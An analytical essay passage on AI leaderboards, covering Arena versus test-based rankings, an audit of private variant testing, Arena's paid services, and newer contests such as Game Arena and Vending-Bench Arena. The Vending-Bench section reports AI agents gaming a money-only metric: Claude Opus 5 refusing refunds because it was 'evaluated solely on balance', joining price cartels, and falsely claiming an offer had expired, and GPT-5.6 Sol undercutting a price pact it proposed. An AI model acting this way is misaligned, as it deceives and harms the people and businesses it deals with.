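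In November 2026, Arena's text ranking differed sharply from a ranking based on tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs the same nine tests on many companies' models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. The table shows Intelligence Index scores, from Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* and *Meta*, beside the Arena ratings for 16–22 November from IT之家.

| Model and reasoning setting | Arena text rating | Intelligence Index |
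|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ±6 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ±6 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ±9 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1503 ±5 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | no current score |

The reasoning settings match for the four models with both scores. Muse Wonder leads Fable 5.2 by eight points on Arena, so it should win about 51% of their battles. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the two are tied there, but they are 21 points apart on the index. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have the same Arena rating but differ by 16 points on the index.

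Extra reasoning does not explain the gap between the Anthropic and Meta models. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per index task, against $6.95 for Muse Wonder. But at its low setting, Fable 5.2 costs $3.10 per task and scores 54, ten points more than Muse Wonder scores at its maximum setting.

Opus 4.6 is harder to place. It came out on 5 February 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6* lists it as deprecated, without a score on the current index. Scores from earlier in the year can't be used instead, because the tests have changed. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9, almost the same as Fable 5.2's 65 in November. A week after the June score, however, the firm replaced some tests with harder ones and gave more weight to tasks for agents. By November, it had also released version 5.0 of the index. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of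 models keeps scores from different versions in separate fields for this reason.

Arena's near-tie between Opus 4.6 and the Fable models has appeared in more than one week's ratings. In early September, IT之家 reported a rating of 1507 for Fable 5, then the leader, and 1505 for Opus 4.6. On coding prompts, Opus 4.6, the older model, led Fable 5 by 1552 to 1551.

One possible explanation is that Fable 5.2 gives better answers and voters don't notice. The votes on mathematics show that people overlook errors, and errors may be harder to catch in the work of stronger models. But Arena's other rankings are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. In the web development ranking, where people vote on websites that the models build, the top ten were spread over 81 points in IT之家's table for the same week, compared with 26 in the text ranking. Fable 5.2, at a slightly lower setting, was first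 with 1824, and no Meta model was in the top ten. Crowds can apparently tell strong models apart when the task is hard enough and the result is easy to see.

That points to a second possibility, that ordinary prompts have become too easy to separate the best models. Both answers were already right in two-thirds of the mathematics battles in 2025, and today's models are better. Over 1,000 of the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied were simple greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, though the replies can't have differed much in quality. Votes like these reflect taste or chance, and if their share grows, the order of the top models will depend increasingly on taste. Weak models would still lose on harder prompts, so the lower part of the ranking could stay informative after the top stopped being so.

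The two rankings also measure performance on different kinds of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, about 60% of the index comes from tests in which the model acts as an agent. In one test, the model works on simulated business projects with thousands of files and can take up to 500 steps. Other parts of the index cover research-level physics, long professional documents and 3,000 factual questions, with credit for not making things up. Little of the index resembles a request for a cover letter or a holiday plan, and nearly all of it is in English. Both rankings could be right if Muse Wonder is as good as Fable 5.2 at everyday conversation but much worse at long technical jobs.

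The index, too, measures more than correctness. In the business test, language models compare the finished documents partly on how professional they look. One of the nine tests comes from Surge, though it counts for only 5% of the total.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human-level AI is impossible. They also criticize crowd-voted leaderboards, concluding that these measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". The part about typical users and queries fits the evidence well, and a company that wants a general chatbot may need to know how a model does with them. "Persuasiveness" goes further than the evidence, since voters also reward correct answers, though imperfectly.

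The two rankings sometimes agree. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 led both the index and Arena's text, code and agent rankings. But rankings with the same leader can still differ in how far ahead it is, and by September Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking by only two points.

Easy prompts and different tasks explain most of what happened in November, including the near-tie on short conversations, the wide gap on long jobs, and the larger differences in Arena's web development ranking. It is still unknown how much voters' mistakes add. Arena could find out by repeating its founders' 2024 comparison with experts, using Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder. If the experts also split about evenly, the prompts are too easy to separate the two models, but if they clearly prefer Fable 5.2, the voters are missing something. A sample of 1,000 comparisons would be accurate to within about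 three percentage points.

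## Whether the companies being ranked can influence the ranking

The companies on Arena's list, like its voters, can affect the ranking. They decide which models to enter, see what visitors ask those models, and since September 2025 have been able to buy evaluations from Arena. None of this requires false votes, and most of it is within the rules, whereas Baidu broke ImageNet's rules by making extra submissions.

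### The audit of April 2025

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper combined records of about two million Arena comparisons with snapshots of the leaderboard, which listed 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes tests of unreleased models from the data it publishes. To find these tests, the researchers ran a program that collected about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it.

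In private variant testing, a company tries several unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard before choosing which one to publish. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on Arena's main text ranking in the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 launch. Meta had 16 more on Arena's image ranking. No university laboratory had any.

The counts are approximate, because models can misidentify their maker. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, for instance, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Meta was also preparing a launch during the period, which favoured a high count, and other companies may have tested as many versions at other times. But Arena's published reply does not dispute the figure of 27.

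Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, a company with models on Arena. They disclose this in the paper and say they began investigating because Cohere's open-weight model seemed to appear less often than its rivals. When they asked Arena in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several versions at once. That month, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions.

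The paper combines observations, experiments and simulations, which support its conclusions to different degrees.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Meta tested 27 private variants | Observed, from the models' own answers |
| Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4% | Estimated from counts of battles |
| Two identical entries scored 17 points apart | Observed in a live test on Arena |
| Testing 20 variants adds about 50 points | Simulated, with an assumed spread of quality |
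| Arena data raised a test score by 112% | Measured on a related test with an AI judge |
| Removing one model can reorder the others | Simulated with four invented models |

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model. Because the votes are limited, some versions will score higher by luck. Suppose also that the ratings scatter by 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 points of the true value. Singh and colleagues use a formula in which a rating based on n votes scatters by about 347/√n points, so a scatter of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. That is slightly more than the 1,000 Arena now requires before listing a model.

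Any one version has a 16% chance of scoring at least 10 points too high. The chance that at least one of the ten will is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. A company that publishes only its highest score will therefore usually publish one that is at least 10 points too high. The next table shows how far, on average, the highest score exceeds the true value.

| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the highest score |
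|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Even 20 points is a small difference in practice, since a model with that lead should win only 53% of its battles. But first and tenth place were only 26 points apart in November 2026, and an extra 20 points would have lifted the tenth model from 1501 to 1521, enough for second place.

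Real versions of a model aren't equally good. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds error with a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the highest will be about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points reflect a real difference in how often people prefer the chosen version. The other 9 are luck, and more votes would remove only those.

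A company that finds a better version by testing has done nothing dishonest, but it has an advantage over a rival that entered only one version. Singh and colleagues simulate a case in which that advantage puts a weaker family of models ahead of a stronger one. Readers who take the rank as a measure of the company's general ability would be misled, even though the listed model would win more votes.

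The researchers also tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. Luck can therefore move a model several places, but one pair of copies is not enough to estimate how much companies gain on average.

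### What companies learn from the votes

A company with a model on Arena receives the prompts that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and another 41 that they class as fully open source received 8.9%. These are shares of all model appearances. Because each battle involves two models, the same prompt can reach two companies.

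Companies that run their own models see every prompt those models receive. If another firm hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On 31 January 2025, a Google model code-named "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers collected. The highest daily figure for any model from Allen AI, a non-profit laboratory, was 6 in 175.

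Singh and colleagues compare companies by their highest daily rates, which exaggerates the contrast. Each rate comes from a sample of 100 to 200 battles, so it is noisy, and the highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high, just as the highest of many ratings does. A company with more models has more chances at a high rate. The estimated shares of all data are better evidence, and they also show a large imbalance.

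The data is more useful to a company when visitors repeat prompts. In 197,217 short conversations that Cohere received from Arena, about a fifth of the prompts each month were duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Most prompts were new, as Arena's own analysis also found, but a developer with one month's prompts would still know a good deal about what visitors would ask the next month.

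Singh and colleagues measured the value of such data by training three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in their training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer was better than one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
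|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data raised the model's win rate against Meta's model from 23.5% to 49.9%, which made the two about level. The reported gain of 112% is relative to the starting rate. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly, so the researchers infer that the model had adapted to Arena without becoming better in general. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model could become much better at answering people's requests without knowing more facts. A test on fresh requests from a different group of users would have distinguished the two possibilities.

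The experiment also doesn't show what any company did with its data. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use the data to improve their ranking, and companies have an obvious reason to do so, but the researchers could not see how the leading models were trained.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes six of the study's claims. One objection concerns the size of the gain from private testing, which the study originally put at about 100 points. The revised version gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summary boxes still says 100 points for ten. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's side, points out that the estimated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants differ, and that choosing a better model is different from choosing one that scored higher by luck.

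This objection is correct. Arena simulated identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found that the best of 50 would gain about 11 points by luck. An appendix to the revised study calculates about 18 for the same case, but its rough formula overstates the average, and an exact calculation gives about 14. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck adds, and most of the 50 points would come from real differences between versions.

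LMArena writes in a post that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is true to the extent that people vote for better answers. But if a company chooses among 27 versions and voters partly reward a cheerful tone, it will be selecting partly for cheerfulness.

Arena's second defence is that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each and publishes the one with the highest score, which will be about 13 points too high. If Arena keeps the old votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the error falls to 13 × 3,000/5,000, or about 8 points. Once the total reaches 27,000 votes, the error is between one and two points. The defence is therefore sound for a model that has been listed for some time, but weaker in the first days after a launch, when journalists report the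 rank. Counting only the new votes would remove the error immediately.

Arena also denied having an "unstated policy". Its published rules of 1 March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024) did say that it would test unreleased models anonymously and give developers the results privately. But the passage on unreleased models did not mention testing several variants of one model, the most useful form of private testing. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test more than one variant, and a later version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, does so.

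On fairness, Arena replied that every developer has the same right to test, as far as its capacity allows. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were part of the study's own experiment, so the total is weak evidence of ordinary practice. An equal right is also of little use to a laboratory that doesn't know about it, and Cohere's researchers had learned of it only by asking.

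The remaining objections concern individual figures. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its data, not 8.8% as an early draft had implied. The study's revised figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so this dispute is mostly about what counts as open. Arena is right that two scores for the same model with overlapping margins of error don't show a real difference, but private testing lets companies exploit that chance variation.

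Arena also rejected the 112% figure, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI model rather than by human voters. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that such data is valuable, but not how much it would raise a model's position on Arena.

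Arena answered the objection about unpublished scores less well than any other. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first responses ignored this point. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of versions the company had tested and all their scores. If every version scored well, the company probably has a strong model family, but if one did much better than the rest, that version may have been lucky or unusually well suited to the voters.

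Singh and colleagues similarly wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to about three private variants at a time. Arena had adopted neither proposal in the policy it updated on 30 April 2026. That policy still permits several variants and gives the results privately to the developer. Keeping the results private does have a purpose, since companies might otherwise stop testing early versions in public. TREC feared that companies would do the same if rivals could advertise a company's low scores.

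Singh and colleagues also criticised the way Arena retires models. During seven weeks in the spring of 2025, 205 of the 243 listed models took part in ten or fewer battles on average, but Arena had officially retired only 47. Retired models keep ratings based on old prompts. In a simulation of four models, the researchers removed one halfway through while the mix of tasks changed, and the other three ended up in a different order. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation demonstrates a risk but does not measure its effect on the real list. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

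### Llama 4 and the model nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and quoted a high Arena score for it. The score belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which the public could not download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version, which entered the ranking in 32nd place, although the experimental one had been near the top.

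The experimental version's high rating was based on real wins, so more votes would not have corrected it as they would a lucky score. The rating fell when Arena later corrected for emoji and tone, so some of the wins probably came from the model's style. The main error was in the label, because readers thought the score described a model they could use. The case is also an unusually clear example of Goodhart's law, since Meta had adjusted a model to please voters and then quoted the votes as evidence of quality.

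Companies can also enter a favourable version of their system in a fixed test. Reiter (2025) describes how OpenAI's published result for o1 on SWE-bench Verified was much higher than an outside researcher's because OpenAI had used a different set-up. Reiter thought the changes might be defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

Arena changed several rules after the Llama 4 episode and the study. It first promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten could have gained 15 points in the example above without receiving the label. The 2026 policy closes this gap by marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release. Under the same policy, Arena ranks only models that the public can use, which addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly.

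The new rules don't stop a company from releasing the version that Arena's voters like best. That is less harmful to customers than what Meta did, because the rating at least applies to the product on sale. But if pleasing voters makes a model worse at other work, customers get the worse model.

### How few votes can decide first place

Private testing matters partly because the leading models are so close in score. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this by looking for the fewest votes whose removal would put a different model first. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough for one version of GPT-4 to overtake another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

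Both decisive votes were upsets in which a leading version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset changes a rating more than an expected result does, just as a chess master loses many points after losing to a beginner. The researchers repeated the analysis on other Arena rankings, two sports, and MT-bench, a set of 80 questions on which experts compared models' answers.

| Contest | Votes or matches | Removals needed to change first place | Share |
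|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

These numbers are a worst case, because a computer picked out the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Few people would conclude from the basketball finding that the sport's results are unreliable. When two chatbots or teams are almost equal, a few results decide which is first.

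Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used experts and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. The researchers found that the gap between two models affects how easily their order changes.

The tiny percentages can also be misleading, because most votes on Arena don't involve the leading models. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes and led the next model by seven points. If its opponents were about as strong as it was, removing about 86 of its wins would have erased the lead. Those wins were 0.001% of the 9.2 million votes in the whole ranking but 2% of the votes on that model.

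Huang and colleagues also cite research on adding or changing votes. One group estimated that a few hundred dishonest votes could significantly change the top of a ranking based on 1.7 million votes. Another found that replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones could move a model by up to five places. Arena limits how often people can vote, checks for bots and filters out abnormal patterns, so the risk depends on how well these defences work. The studies show the ranking is vulnerable but give no evidence that a company has tried to exploit this.

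### What Arena sells

When Arena became a company in 2025, its founders had not decided how it would make money. The company wrote at the time that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". That September, it launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. The buyers are AI developers and other businesses that use models, so Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks.

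Customers get a detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors rate their models. According to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams*, they also get a guaranteed delivery time and samples of the feedback to check the results against. The public can still use the models, vote and read the rankings without paying. Free access gives Arena its votes, and the ranking's fame advertises the paid service.

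Arena's annualised revenue, recent revenue projected over a full year, reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that customers pay for what they use and have no subscription commitment. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026. In October they invested another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

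Arena's revenue rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts that customers pay for, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more versions. Singh and colleagues recommended a strict limit on private variants before the paid service existed. Such a limit might now cost Arena money, depending on how much of this testing customers pay for.

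Paying Arena could also help a company's ranking without anyone at Arena changing a score. A customer that buys detailed feedback learns what voters like and can train its next model accordingly. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Surge AI, which sell human feedback that developers use to improve their models. If a customer's model then rises, the votes behind the rise are real. But as with private testing, the model may have become more useful in general or only more appealing to Arena's visitors.

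The two firms that led the October investment in Arena have also backed companies it ranks. Lightspeed Venture Partners has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. Each would gain if its own AI company ranked higher, but would lose money on Arena if customers stopped trusting the ranking.

### Who pays for a test

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a reason to favour a particular result, whether or not the result is biased. Credit ratings illustrate how researchers can test whether a conflict of interest has led to bias. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the borrowers instead. Many people blamed this change for the high ratings of risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial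 crisis, although mistaken forecasts of house prices could also explain those ratings.

Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, which made a comparison possible. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. The rise was limited to bonds where the conflict of interest was strongest, such as those likely to bring in large fees. This is evidence of bias, because S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's when its source of payment changed.

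FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a conflict of interest can damage trust even without such evidence. Epoch AI built the benchmark and presented it in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved at most 2%. Epoch revealed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from saying so sooner, and accepted that it should have insisted on more openness.

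OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but Epoch noted that OpenAI had probably used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch had also withheld some problems from OpenAI, so the suspicion can be tested. A model trained on the shared problems should do noticeably better on those than on the withheld ones.

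Arena is better protected against bias than a rating agency in one respect, because its staff don't judge the models. Visitors vote without seeing the models' names, and outsiders can recalculate ratings from the votes Arena releases. But the staff do decide which models to compare, how often to show each one, when to retire a model, which votes to discard and which features of style to correct for. The style corrections have moved well-known models up and down the list, so these decisions can affect the ranking even when there are good reasons for them.

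The results show no sign that money buys a high place, but they are weak evidence. OpenAI could easily afford Arena's services and had no model in the top ten in November 2026, but its models might have ranked even lower without whatever it spent. A better test would resemble the study of bond ratings. Researchers would compare how each customer's ranking changed after it began to pay with how the rankings of similar companies that did not pay changed. They would also check whether the customer's models improved by as much on tests that Arena doesn't run.

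To judge whether companies are influencing the ranking, outsiders would need to know who Arena's customers are, when they started paying and how many private variants each had tested. Database companies faced a similar problem in the 1980s, and their council made every member publish a full report that rivals could challenge. Arena gives each customer its private results separately, so rivals cannot examine anything until the chosen model appears on the public list.

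## Newer public contests compared with the crowd-voted arena

Holding a contest without human voters is one way to stop companies from tuning models to voters' tastes. In Kaggle's Game Arena, AI models play chess and other games against each other. In Alpha Arena they trade with real money, and in Vending-Bench Arena they run competing vending machines in a simulation. In Agent Island they vote each other out, as contestants do on reality television. In June 2026, Arena itself launched Agent Arena, a ranking that scores models on recorded work.

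Some organisers explain their contests by comparing them with the crowd vote. Google's launch post for Game Arena, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, accepts that human judging solved two problems with fixed tests: memorised answers, and scores too close to 100% to separate the best models. But it objects to "the inherent subjectivity of human preferences". *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) credits Chatbot Arena with inspiring the project but has the models compete directly, with no human raters.

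A model can't win a game of chess by giving a longer or more cheerful answer, so style doesn't affect the result. The ranking can still be unreliable, because it depends on which task the organizers choose and whether they run it often enough.

| Contest | Who sets the task | What decides the winner | Runs behind the rank | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Visitors | Visitors' votes | Thousands of votes for most leading models | Ratings with margins of error |
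| Game Arena, chess exhibition | Organisers | Knockout matches | Up to four games a match | Live broadcasts with commentary |
| Game Arena, chess ranking | Organisers | Games between every pair | At least 40 games a pair | A rating list |
| Vending-Bench Arena, July 2026 | Organisers | Money at the end of a simulated year | Six | Balances and extracts from logs |
| Agent Island | A researcher | Votes by eliminated models | 999 games | Skill estimates and full logs |
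| Agent Arena, coding, November 2026 | Users | Four signals from working sessions | 1,064,228 sessions | An index, with costs and times |

### Chess as a show and as a ranking

Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena in August 2025 with an exhibition of eight general-purpose models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, the format was a knockout with matches of up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points won the match.

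The organisers designed the exhibition to be watched. Magnus Carlsen and other grandmasters commented on YouTube broadcasts that showed the models' reasoning, in a format that Esports Radar compared to esports. PedroPinhata (2025) reported that all four winners on the first day won 4–0, but the article's headline, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, named only Grok 4. Grok 4 then needed a tiebreak to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the semi-final, and lost the final to OpenAI's o3. Outlook India's *OpenAI Vs Grok, AI Chess Final* billed the final as a renewal of the rivalry between Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

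A short knockout is an unreliable way to find the best player. Suppose the best of eight models has a 60% chance of winning each game against any opponent, and there are no draws. In a four-game round, it has a 48% chance of winning at least three games and a 21% chance of tying 2–2 and then winning a deciding game. It therefore wins a round about 68% of the time, and wins all three rounds, and so the tournament, about 32% of the time.

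Google had said from the start that the exhibition would not determine the ranking, and had promised more than a hundred games between every pair of models. The organisers later gave the number as "40+", most of them played off camera, in a statement quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. Eight models make 28 pairs, so 40 games a pair comes to at least 1,120 games. With that many, the model in the example above would finish first more than 95% of the time.

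The ranking gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 a rating of 1395, so o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4. The televised final therefore put the two in the right order, but it could not have measured the gap between them. Game Arena is evidence that an organiser can put on a show without harming the measurement, as long as the ranking comes from other games.

Playing more games doesn't show whether a chess ranking reflects ability beyond chess. Google calls games "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence", but acknowledges in the same post that specialised chess programs would beat all of these models. Those programs can only play chess, so a system can be strong at chess without having general ability. General-purpose models may still rank in the same order at chess as at other work, but showing that requires evidence from the other work.

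In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that models must play both sides, so a high Werewolf rating combines skill at detecting lies with skill at telling them. Of these two skills, most people who use an assistant want only the ability to detect lies.

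Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls Game Arena "independent", but Google owns Kaggle and enters its own models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf at the time. Kaggle publishes the software that runs the games, which makes it hard to fake a result. The choice of games is harder to check, because any choice favours some skills over others. Nothing suggests that Google picked games to suit Gemini, but the question doesn't arise in a crowd-voted arena, where visitors choose the tasks.

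### Luck in poker and trading

The better poker player often loses because of the cards. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental difficulty in scoring the game. The benchmark tests programs against a superhuman opponent at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, the form of poker that Game Arena also uses. It corrects scores with AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result was luck and subtracts it, without favouring either player on average.

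With AIVAT, a poker match needs only a tenth as many hands to reach the same certainty. For a fixed number of hands, the margin of error is about three times smaller (√10 is 3.2). Viewers don't get this correction from a poker broadcast that shows only the chips won.

Luck is harder to remove from a trading contest such as Alpha Arena. The results depend on future market prices, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Mistakes also lose real money. Hugging Face's *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), a community post about a similar live contest, Ante, argues that agents should face such conditions because in actual use they "spend money, use tools, adapt strategies".

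But a market provides only one history. In a hypothetical example, six models with no skill trade for 30 days, and luck moves each account up or down by about 3% a day. After 30 days, a typical account will be up or down about 16% (3% × √30), and the luckiest of the six will on average be up about 21%, which would look to viewers like a clear win. A model with a real advantage of 0.1% a day would have to trade for about 3,500 days before anyone could clearly distinguish its record from luck.

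Opening more accounts for each model would help less than dealing more poker hands, because all the accounts would face the same market. A month of trading can show that a model avoids ruin under one set of conditions, but it is very weak evidence about which of the surviving models is best.

### A tie in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, built Vending-Bench to test whether an AI agent can run a business for a long time without losing track. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which the model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, and its score is the average of five runs. According to TechFeed, each model starts with $500, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

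In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. They are told that their rivals are AI models but see only human pseudonyms for them. The ranking depends only on final bank balances.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in July 2026. *Your AI Will Cheat on Its Own Test* (Stratta, 2026) summarises Andon Labs' report, in which Opus 5 and Sol tied for first over six runs. TechFeed lists Sol first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. The two accounts are compatible, because if each balance varied by about $1,000 from run to run, two equal models would differ by at least $400 about half the time by chance.

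| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance | about $7,400 | about $7,000 |
| Refund requests approved | about 71% | about 10% |
| Refunds paid over six runs | $655 | $8.54 |
| Price agreements broken | 2 | 11 |

Sol's refunds cost it about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance. A shop owner choosing an agent would care about the difference in refund rates, but it barely affects a ranking by money, and the small effect it has favors the model that refused to pay. In an example of Goodhart's law, Opus 5 justified refusing refunds in its log on the ground that it was "being evaluated solely on balance sheet performance".

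The logs also show that Opus 5 wrote early on that price-fixing was "illegal under the Sherman Act", an American competition law. It later joined a price cartel and called the arrangement "just good business". Near the end of one run, it offered to buy surplus water from its rivals, and Sol shipped 150 bottles before being paid. Opus 5 then emailed that the offer had expired, which was false, and that it would not pay. The next morning it reversed itself and paid the $90, which is the only part of this episode that a final balance records.

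Sol treated customers better but also misbehaved. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. A second ranking based on refunds would not have shown this, just as the ranking by money did not show the refunds.

Six runs are too few to separate two close balances, but they give stronger evidence about conduct. Opus 5 formed cartels in all six, which, even allowing for the small sample, is hard to reconcile with a true rate below about 54% under the same conditions. Those conditions were artificial, however, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. In one run, the model's reasoning described collusion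 as "allowed in this simulation".

Few people will read thousands of messages, so most rely on summaries, several of which contain mistakes about this contest. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both gave Opus 5's balance in the competition as $11,182, which was actually its single-player average. The error made a tie look like a clear victory. Stratta writes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, formed no cartels, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still formed them, though less than previous models did.

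Company leaders quote these results too, and the contest is no less useful for advertising because it is scored by money instead of votes. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised GPT-5.5's win over Claude Opus 4.7. The article credits GPT-5.5 with "clean tactics".

### Models as the jury

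Agent Island returns to voting, but the voters are the competing AI models. Seven randomly chosen models play each game under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain, so a finalist that betrayed rivals to survive must ask those same rivals for their votes.

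Murphy ran 999 seven-player games with 49 models and rated the models with an extension of the method behind Arena's ratings. Each model has a skill λ, and its chance of winning a game is its λ divided by the sum of all seven players' λs. GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated λ of 5.64. Against six opponents who each had a λ of 1, it would win 5.64/11.64 of its games, or about 48%, compared with 14% if all seven players were equal. It won 68 of the 152 games it played, or 45%.

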